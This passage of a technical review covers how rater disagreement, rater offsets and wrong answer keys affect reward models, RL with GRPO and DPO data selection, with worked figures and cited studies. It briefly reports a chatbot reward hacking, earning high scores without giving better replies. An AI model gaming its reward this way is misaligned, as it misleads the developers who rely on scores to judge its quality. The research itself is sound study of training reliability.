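The order of the items is less secure. Suppose one item should be "yes" 90% of the time and another 70%, but raters flip 40% of the first item's labels and only 5% of the second's. The recorded "yes" rates are then 58% and 68%, which reverses the order. Menon and colleagues proved that the order is preserved if errors are most common where η is near one half and become rarer on either side, and if a technical condition is met, which is always the case when both labels have the same flip rate. The threshold model of raters fits this pattern if everyone's cut-off is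 in the right place.

These results assume a very flexible model and a great deal of data. A model's remaining error can also be up to 1 / (1 − 2f) times larger against clean labels than against noisy ones, where f is the highest flip rate. That is tenfold if raters flip the hardest items 45% of the time. In an experiment with handwritten sixes and sevens, Menon and colleagues flipped labels more often near the dividing line. A simple linear model got 98.7% of the clean test labels right when 16% of the labels were flipped, and 69% when 45% were flipped.

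The guarantee also holds only for a cut-off of one half. A platform might require more than an 80% chance that a post is abusive before removing it. If raters flip a post's label 20% of the time, a true chance of 80% appears in the data as 68%. The platform would have to know each post's flip rate to apply its rule correctly.

### A lasting offset moves the line

The guarantee fails when raters share an offset. In the earlier example of raters who all used a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0, an item at 0.3 got the wrong label 58% of the time. Every item between the official cut-off and the raters' cut-off gets the wrong label more than half the time. With more data, a model only learns the raters' cut-off more precisely.

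A reward model trained on scores can go wrong when some raters score consistently higher than others. Among the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, rater A's average score for boundaries was 1.69 points above rater C's on a five-point scale. All three scored every reply, but larger projects usually divide the work. If A had scored only one chatbot's replies and C only another's, a reward model could have learned that the first chatbot's style was worth an extra 1.69 points. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem with scores from 0 to 100, where fitting a model to all raters' scores together confuses their scoring habits with the quality of the replies.

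When raters choose between two replies, their general strictness doesn't affect the choice, but a lasting taste does. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the shorter reply and 40% always prefer the longer one. The reward gap will be 0.41, the same as if every rater chose the shorter reply 60% of the time. If the developer then hires raters with the opposite mix of tastes, the gap becomes −0.41, although the replies haven't changed.

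### When hard cases spoil easy ones

Hard cases in the training data can also lead a model to misjudge items on which everyone agrees. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, called this "hard case bias" and measured it as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong as a result. They assumed that all raters agree on an easy item and that each rater in effect flips a coin on a hard one.

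Their first result concerns a learner that draws whichever straight line makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. In the worst case, the hard items form a narrow band close to the true line, with a few easy items between the band and the line. The labels in the band are random, but by chance one label will be somewhat more common than the other. If the difference is larger than the number of easy items in between, the learner makes fewer mistakes by moving its line to the far side of the band, and it then gets all of those easy items wrong.

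If 1,500 of 10,000 items are hard, a surplus of two standard deviations is about 2 × √1,500, or 77 labels. Up to 77 of the 8,500 easy items (about 0.9%) could then end up on the wrong side. With a million items and the same share of hard ones, the percentage falls to about 0.09%, because a random surplus grows only with the square root of the number of items.

That learner is impractical because finding the line with the fewest mistakes takes too long on a large dataset. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov therefore also studied the voted perceptron, an algorithm then widely used in language processing. It moves its line after each mistake, and moves it further when the misclassified item is far from the line. In an unfavourable layout, with all the hard items far out on one side, their random labels keep moving the line away from its correct position. The algorithm then misclassifies a constant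 share of the easy items, however much data it receives. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov proved this only for a simplified version in which the line shifts but does not turn, and the result does not apply directly to neural networks.

On real data, the effect was small. In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) had 20 annotators decide whether words in ten texts were related in meaning to anything earlier in the text. A linear classifier trained only on words that annotators widely agreed on got 78.1% of the easy test words right. Adding hard words to the training data reduced this to 76.4% but raised accuracy on hard test words from 64.3% to 65.4%.

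The cause was easy to trace because the classifier used only two measures of relatedness, one based on a dictionary and the other on how words appear together in newspaper articles. The dictionary measure was wrong about some hard words. It linked "deck", meaning an observation deck, to "buy", because "deck" can also mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. After training on such words, the classifier gave the dictionary measure less weight and missed easy links such as the one between "stall" and "market". A classifier with richer information might have learned when the dictionary measure was reliable. That may be why the problem is less serious for large neural networks, though neither study tested this.

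### Reward gaps on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether reward models give the two replies in a disputed pair closer scores, as the Bradley–Terry model implies they should. By their definition, raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They inspected a sample of these pairs from each dataset and attributed 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 at least partly to how long or detailed the replies were. They attributed 14% and 24%, respectively, at least partly to errors in a reply.

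They then trained reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that a MultiPref model assigned to whichever reply it scored higher:

| How raters judged the pair | Model trained on majority labels | Model trained on every rater's label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Disagreed | 0.80 | 0.66 |
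| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Both models' score gaps were at least as large for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. The gaps were smaller for ties, so they could indicate that two replies were similar in quality, but not that people disagreed about them. When Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to predict which pairs were disputed, the results were slightly worse than guessing.

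Part of this may come from how the researchers chose the disputed pairs. They included a pair only if at least one rater had more than a slight preference. The replies in such pairs probably differ a lot, and a reward model may react to that difference. The results were also less stark for a model that predicted HelpSteer2 scores directly. When trained on aggregated scores, it scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart in agreed pairs and 1.22 points apart in disputed ones.

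The two columns show different faults. The model trained on majority labels was overconfident because it gave its favoured reply a probability of about 0.8 on most pairs that were not ties, but matched only 66% of individual raters' verdicts. The model trained on every label matched 65% and gave probabilities of about 0.67, which is close to correct on average. But its probabilities were just as low for pairs on which raters agreed, so they did not show which pairs were contested.

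More recent results from Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) support the point about overall confidence. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, they trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels, and found smaller reward gaps with soft labels. They compared gaps only across all pairs together, so their work doesn't test the finding that disputed and agreed pairs get similar gaps.

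They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, whose pairs mostly have a clearly better reply, and on PPE-P, which contains ordinary human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
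|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

On ordinary preferences, training on majority labels gave worse probabilities with both training sets, and three of the four models did worse than always predicting 50%. On RewardBench, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels did better by both measures. Confident predictions score better when nearly every pair has a clear winner, so a developer who tests only on such pairs could easily miss the problem.

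Some reward models can detect disputes from the text, so part of the limitation seems to come from using a single score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings of the same reply often form separate clusters. A model trained to predict a range of rewards predicted more clusters where people disagreed more. Zhang and colleagues also had some success with a reward model that predicts a spread of scores.

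### Confident behaviour where raters split

Inflated score gaps matter most when a contested quality conflicts with one that everyone values. Suppose being correct is worth 2.94 points, being short is worth 0.41, and the two add up. A long, correct reply then beats a short, wrong one by 2.53 points. If majority labels have pushed both gaps up to the same size, the two replies tie, and training a chatbot on these scores would not favor the correct one.

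Reinforcement learning can turn even an accurate small gap into firm behaviour. The usual method rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a weight β. At the best balance between the two,

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(d/β)

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, a gap of 0.41 and a β of 1 lead it to give A 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters choose A. With a β of 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. Soft labels alone therefore cannot prevent one-sided behaviour if the penalty is weak.

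Fang and colleagues trained a small chatbot against these reward models. With the reward model built on majority labels, the chatbot soon began reward hacking, which means earning high scores without giving better replies. The kind of label made little difference when the reward models only picked the best of several finished replies. A larger reward model judged the quality of the replies, so the experiment does not show how people would have rated them.

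The direct evidence of misplaced confidence comes mainly from classifiers. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares classifiers trained on the HateXplain posts. On posts that split workers between "hateful" and "offensive", the classifier trained on majority labels was right 59.5% of the time, and its average confidence when wrong was 71%. Training on soft labels reduced that confidence to 65%. Predicting many annotators' labels separately and averaging the predictions reduced it to 50%.

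Neither method made the classifiers more accurate on disputed posts. All three were right on 80% to 83% of the agreed posts but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the "right" answer on a disputed post is whatever two out of three workers chose, and another three might have chosen differently. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that reward models are overconfident in the same way.

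AI models used as judges also prefer one reply where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues gave one such judge pairs of replies that people disagreed about, in which one reply complied with a request and the other refused. It preferred the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that prompting a judge to state its confidence still leaves large errors, while further training on the spread of human preferences reduces them considerably.

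A developer may reasonably decide that a chatbot should refuse a contested request whenever some people would find compliance unsafe. A judge that picks a clear winner despite such disagreement can count that policy as a failure. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge, and found 21 on which people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse. The judge preferred the complying reply on all 21.

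## What wrong answer keys do to reinforcement learning

When a model trains against an answer key instead of many raters' choices, no other votes can outweigh one person's mistake. The damage depends largely on whether the model ever gives the wrong answer that the key marks as correct.

### One group of eight attempts

The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most popular algorithm for this, the push on each attempt is called its advantage:

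advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a developer trains a model on the starlight question from Humanity's Last Exam, whose key gave −√2 when the correct answer was 2 − √2. Out of eight attempts, three reach the correct answer, one makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, and four make other mistakes. Only the attempt that matches the key gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The attempt that matches the key has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or +2.65, and every other attempt, including the three correct ones, gets −0.125 / 0.331, or −0.38.

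| Final answer | Attempts | Advantage of each with the wrong key | Advantage of each with the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − √2 (correct) | 3 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| −√2 (the key's mistake) | 1 | +2.65 | −0.77 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

Training discourages the three correct attempts exactly as much as the four that went wrong in other ways. It also reinforces the slip about twice as strongly as a correct key would have reinforced each correct attempt, because fewer attempts made the slip than got the right answer. When a share p of the group is rewarded, each rewarded attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p) / p), which grows as p shrinks.

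If none of the eight attempts matches the key, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key can therefore produce the same score, zero out of eight, as a question that has a correct key but is too hard for the model.

That record is a poor guide even to difficulty. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model five times on 1,023 maths problems. Of 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one run, a model solved 116 at least once when given 128 attempts.

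Training on other questions can eventually let a model solve a hard one. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a graph-search task that their model initially never solved. Several methods designed for sparse rewards failed, but adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the task. Training on other questions does not help in this way when the answer key is wrong, because a correct solution will never match the key.

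### Wrong keys the model can and cannot reach

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. The −√2 in the example is active. In practice the difference is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability. If the model gives the key's wrong answer 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it. If it gives that answer 5% of the time, about 34% will.

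A formula for marking errors in general leads to the same distinction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors and describe how much rewards can teach by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of correct attempts that do not. Perfect marking gives a J of 1. At 0 the rewards carry no information, and below 0 they favour wrong answers. If a question's key is wrong, no correct attempt earns a reward, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is simply −ρ⁺. In the starlight group, one of the five wrong attempts earned a reward, so J is −0.2. An inactive label gives a J of 0. A model can still improve overall, because what it learns from soundly marked questions carries over to the others.

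Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on 800 maths problems and replaced a set share of the keys. For inactive labels they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels they used wrong answers that the model itself gave during training. The table shows average scores on six maths tests, on which the model scored 24.8% before training:

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with label correction | Active | Active, with label correction |
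|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems had a usable answer key, but the model gained more than 11 points. With 90% active labels, it did worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, maths scores differed by less than two points between the two kinds of label, but the gap was wider on three tests of general knowledge and science. At 70%, the model averaged 54.7% on these three tests after training with inactive labels and 46.7% after training with active ones.

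The label correction in the table is Yang and colleagues' Online Label Refinement. After a few passes through the data, it replaces a question's key with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the attempts has been growing and the answer has also been the most common one over the training so far. The idea is that practice on correctly labelled problems makes correct answers more common on the mislabelled ones too. In a run with 50% active labels, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. On average, the method added 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones.

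The size of the gain at any one noise level is less certain. With active labels, the corrected model did better when half the keys were wrong (41.9%) than when 30% were (38.7%), which suggests that chance moves these averages by a few points.

A more basic limit is that the supporting theory assumes the model starts out more likely to give the true answer than the wrong answer in the key. Yang and colleagues also set aside questions whose true answer the model cannot reach. On a difficult item with a tempting wrong answer, the model may grow more confident in that answer, and the method would then write the mistake into the key because of that confidence.

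### How much harm do wrong keys do?

Two other studies from 2026 seem to reach conflicting conclusions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles. When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, most of their models scored close to those trained on the original keys. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science even when 70% of the keys were wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

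In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when every answer key was wrong than when the keys were correct. With wrong keys, it did no better than a model rewarded for putting its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was. So when a model improves on wrong keys, it may only be learning the expected format.

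Zhu and Kang also tried five newer algorithms with half the keys wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none was consistently better than GRPO with the same wrong keys. One of the five corrects the rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. This is probably because it assumes that errors are random, whereas a wrong key causes the same error every time.

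The three studies made their wrong keys differently:

| | Yang and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Training problems | 800 in maths | Up to 2,048 per subject | 12,769 in maths |
| Wrong key | An unlikely string, or a wrong answer given during training | The model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts | A wrong answer the model gave before training |
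| How they knew it was wrong | It differed from the original key | A marking program rejected it | AI models and a marking program rechecked it, and people inspected samples |

The rechecking matters because some supposedly wrong keys were right. Zhu and Kang sampled 20 keys from an earlier study's data, in which every key was meant to be wrong, and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. After checking all the data, they removed 16.4% of it. They argue that such mistakes made earlier studies too optimistic about training on wrong keys.

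Some of the keys that Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong may also have been right, since they relied on a marking program alone. If 16.4% of them were right, a nominal 30% of wrong keys would actually be about 25%, and 70% would be about 59%. That would weaken their results a little, but it could not explain why some models coped with a nominal 70%.

The conflict is partly about what counts as a small loss. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. If the loss grew evenly in between, it would be about 3.3 points at 30%. Rahman and colleagues could reasonably call training curves that far apart "close", while Zhu and Kang count the same gap as harm. The evidence for the word "destructive" in Zhu and Kang's title comes mostly from experiments in which at least half the keys were wrong.

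Another explanation for such conflicts, from Gupta and Joshi, is that the reassuring studies flipped rewards at random while the alarming one used the model's own mistakes. In one study they review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% without flips. On a flipped question, every wrong answer earns the same reward, so the model has no single mistake to learn. This doesn't explain the findings of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes.

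Their choice of problems may matter more. They kept only problems the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could learn from every problem with a correct answer key. They also used a learning rate one-fifth of Zhu and Kang's and a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which Zhu and Kang left out. Any of these could have limited the damage, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

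The effect of wrong keys also depends on the model. Llama's training rewards were nearly the same whether the keys were right or wrong, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that even its correct maths answers often came with reasoning that did not support them, and they conclude that it was memorising. After they trained a Llama model further on maths texts and worked solutions, it improved even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

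The harm does not show in the reward. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model's average reward during training was about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give and could easily match. When allowed several tries at each test problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

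Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. They checked 600 training items and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original items than on the corrected ones. Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that ordinary mistakes do harm, though most training sets probably contain fewer mistakes.

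### When the wrong keys are on the hardest problems

In real question sets, wrong keys tend to be concentrated among the questions that models fail, but none of the three studies reproduced this pattern. Yang and colleagues set the share of wrong keys without regard to difficulty, and Zhu and Kang varied how many keys were wrong rather than which problems had them. Rahman and colleagues chose problems at random after removing those that the model never solved, where wrong keys would be most common. Gupta and Joshi's review doesn't describe any experiment that placed wrong keys mainly on the hardest problems either.

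Wrong answer keys could do either less or more harm when they fall on very hard problems. The model may rarely produce the answer in the wrong key, so the key would have no effect for most of training. But if the model does produce that answer, there may be no correct attempts in the group or on similar problems to offset the reward it gets.

Wrong keys can also affect a larger share of what the model learns as training goes on. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, all of them among the hardest 100. At first, the model gets mixed results on most problems, so wrong keys affect a small part of what it learns. Once it solves the other 900 every time, those problems produce no advantage, and the model can learn only from the hardest 100, 30% of which have wrong keys.

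The closest real evidence comes from programming tasks, where hidden tests take the place of an answer key. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model must fix a reported software bug. A test can reject a correct fix by demanding something the report never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. They used two AI models to look for such tests, and counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that one of the models judged reasonable.

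In a training set of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from another study showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%. A faulty test can be the reason that nobody solves a task, so these figures don't show that harder tasks have worse tests. When the auditors repaired tasks by stating the missing requirement, the model solved them 2.1 more times out of eight on average. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven.

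During training, the faulty tasks that the model had never solved almost never produced mixed rewards, so it learned very little from them. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of all the groups it learned from. Removing the never-solved tasks brought no gain on average. Training on the same number of audited tasks, matched for difficulty, raised scores on two sets of new tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

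Wrong answer keys could do more damage than these tests. An answer that matches a wrong key is always wrong, whereas a fix that passes an overly strict test is often correct and happens to match an unstated detail. Zhang and colleagues also found tests with the opposite fault, which let wrong fixes pass. These wrong fixes made up about a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed. Unlike the overly strict tests, the tests that let them through were common at every level of difficulty. Adding new tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model, but this doesn't show what catching the rest would do.

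## Down-weighting or removing contested cases

The simplest response to a doubtful label is to leave it out of training or make it count for less. To find doubtful labels, developers can look at the raters' votes or at how a model behaves on each item.

### Filters, weights and suspect labels

An agreement filter keeps an item only if enough raters chose the same label. With five raters and a threshold of 80%, it keeps votes of 5–0 and 4–1 and drops votes of 3–2. The filter is imprecise with so few raters. If people are evenly divided over an item, five of them will vote 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time, so many contested items pass.

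Down-weighting keeps a contested item but multiplies its loss by a number that falls as disagreement rises. A natural choice is the majority's lead, 2q − 1, where q is the majority's share of the votes. A pair with a 95–5 split then gets a weight of 0.9, and a pair with a 60–40 split gets 0.2. With majority labels, training still keeps widening the reward gap for the 60–40 pair, but at a fifth of the unweighted speed. Weights help mainly when a model has to compromise between items, because the compromise then favours the clear ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead changes the training target, using judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. Training requires the stronger preference to have a reward gap at least as large as that of the weaker one.

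Many datasets have only one label per item, so there are no votes to count. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, finds suspect labels using a classifier that has not trained on the items it checks. For each label, the method averages the probability that the classifier gives that label on items that carry it. If this average is 0.7 for "offensive", a post labelled "normal" becomes suspect when the classifier gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7 or more. The method assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators confuse two labels equally often on every item. Dawid and Skene's model makes a similar assumption, which failed on the dentists' X-rays.

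Dataset cartography, introduced by Swayamdipta and colleagues in 2020, follows a model through training. It records the probability that the model gives to the recorded label after each pass through the data, then takes the average ("confidence") and the spread ("variability"). Three invented items show the regions of the resulting map:

| Region | Probability of the recorded label after four passes | Confidence | Variability |
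|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

"Ambiguous" here means the model's predictions waver, even if the item's wording is clear. Swayamdipta and colleagues found many wrong labels in the hard-to-learn region. Training on the ambiguous items alone often helped a model handle new kinds of data, though it needed some easy items to learn at all.

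### Mixed results from agreement filters

Dropping low-agreement items has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), an offensive-language classifier did better when trained on 900 unanimous items than on a larger set that also included disputed ones. A classifier trained on low-agreement items from the target domain even did worse than one trained only on general-purpose data.

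*Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (2023) reports the opposite. Volunteers had transcribed handwritten text, and the researchers trained a model on the transcriptions that agreed most closely:

| Minimum agreement | Share of training data kept (approximate) | Characters the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 4.95% |
| 90% | 75% | 5.53% |
| 97% | 50% | 6.63% |
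| 99% | 30% | 7% |

The stricter filters also left less data, which could explain the whole decline. *HPSCAN* (2023), a study of how people group points in a scatterplot, has the same problem. Filtering for agreement made its model worse, but more data generally helped across 28 models trained on different amounts of it.

The kind of hard case may also matter. A smudged word has a right reading, and a consensus transcription is often close to it even when volunteers differ, whereas a 3–2 vote on whether a post is offensive may mostly reflect who was on the panel.

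Removing only the most contested cases seems less risky than filtering strictly. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven annotators classified each tissue image. Training without the images that had a 4–3 vote gave slightly better results than training on all of them, while training on only the easiest images gave worse results.

### Two opposite rules for preference pairs

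The sharpest conflict concerns preference pairs, and in particular Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the chatbot's own probabilities as a reward. A reply's implicit reward is

r = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant. The implicit reward gap is the preferred reply's reward minus the rejected reply's. The loss is −ln(1 / (1 + e^−gap)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of −2 gives 2.13.

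Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by this loss. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and scored the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's scores. They then trained models on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. This raised a Mistral model's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and a Llama model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Corrected for the judge's bias toward long replies, the gains were 12 points and 6.7 points.

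Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was about 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that overly difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity.

They argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the harm. Their better evidence is that reversing only the labels that a separate reward model rejected brought marginal gains. They also found that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, but this is weak evidence, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three-quarters wrong. However, two of the three hardest pairs that they print look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text, and the preferred reply enthuses about football tickets while the rejected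 one answers "Yes."

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, scored pairs with an outside model that had already gone through preference training and kept the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Since a smaller gap means a higher loss, these are the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. Qi and colleagues reason that a pair with a gap near zero produces a stronger gradient than one the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

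They tested their rule on four datasets, and compared it with the method of Gao and colleagues, also limited to 10% of the data. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Gao and colleagues' method, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.44% |
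| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 18.74% |

They also trained reward models on different shares of SHP, the only one of the four datasets with human preferences. Accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5% of pairs, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of them. They base their advice to keep 10% to 15% on these results, although accuracy varies by only about a point from 10% upwards.

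### Can both results hold?

The table's random column explains much of the conflict. In every dataset, training on a random tenth of the pairs scored within about 1.3 points of training on all of them, and on Skywork it scored higher. These datasets are highly redundant, so a good result from the hardest tenth does not show that those pairs are far more useful for training than others. The hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

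The comparison also put Gao and colleagues' approach at a disadvantage, because they advise keeping at least half the data and warn that keeping only the very easiest pairs lowers performance. Their gains came from removing the hardest pairs and keeping a large, varied set. Both sets of results can therefore be accurate, but the general claims that hard pairs do harm and that they are the most useful for training cannot both be true of the same model trained on the same pairs.

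In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) strengthen the case for redundancy. Their models scored 3 to 8 points higher when trained on only the 10% of UltraFeedback with the largest margins than when trained on the full dataset. They ranked pairs by combining implicit margins with margins from an outside reward model. They also found that the two kinds of margin correlate only weakly, so a pair can be hard by one measure and easy by the other.

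This suggests that a model learns most from a pair when one reply is clearly better but the model has not yet learned to tell which. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) develop this more specific explanation in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* They score each pair by subtracting the size of the chatbot's implicit gap from the size of the outside reward model's gap, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. This method worked better than selecting by either gap alone.

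Keeping the signs of the gaps can greatly change how valuable a pair looks. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model wrongly preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the chatbot preferred the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 6.2 − (−5.5), or 11.7, which makes the mislabelled pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting their sizes gives only 0.7. Qi and colleagues rank by signed gaps, so they first select the pairs on which the scoring model contradicts the label. If that model contradicts 20% of the labels, the selected 10% will all be such pairs. Some will be useful corrections and others will be wrong labels. Their argument about gradients covers neither, because it assumes gaps of zero or more.

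The training method may explain some of the harm. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, note that DPO can lower the probability of both replies when they are very similar. They used DPO on the easier pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred reply on the hardest tenth or so. With this method, a Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Imitating the preferred replies in the hard pairs also worked better than discarding those pairs. But the win rate fell to 3.8% when they treated half the pairs this way, and the method did worse than ordinary DPO on another test, Arena-Hard.

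### Do these measures find the items people disagree on?

These results don't show what happens when a developer removes pairs that divide people. Most of the labels came from AI models or automatic scoring, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues compared their measure with the votes of several raters. Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such measures identify disputed pairs, because the reward models they trained on MultiPref scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

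Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, tested the link directly for classifiers. Using 29 models, they compared 11 model-based measures of difficulty with the spread of votes on sentence pairs for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 votes each. The measures included cartography's confidence, the share of models that got an item wrong, and how early in training a model got it right. Rank correlations (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 on image captions and from −0.02 to 0.25 on sentences from more varied sources.

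Cartography's confidence was among the best measures on the captions, at up to 0.44, but reached only 0.11 to 0.23 on the other sentences. Measures that ignore the recorded label did worse, partly because models often give the same answer with high confidence where people disagree. The models were small and the researchers did not tune them individually, so stronger models might track human disagreement more closely.

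The correlation is weak, but there is still some overlap. Mickus and colleagues found that models fail more often on items that people disagree about. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that using a stronger model to select hard test items yields more items with low agreement. Removing items that are hard for a model will therefore remove some contested items, along with difficult items that have sound labels and items that are mislabeled.

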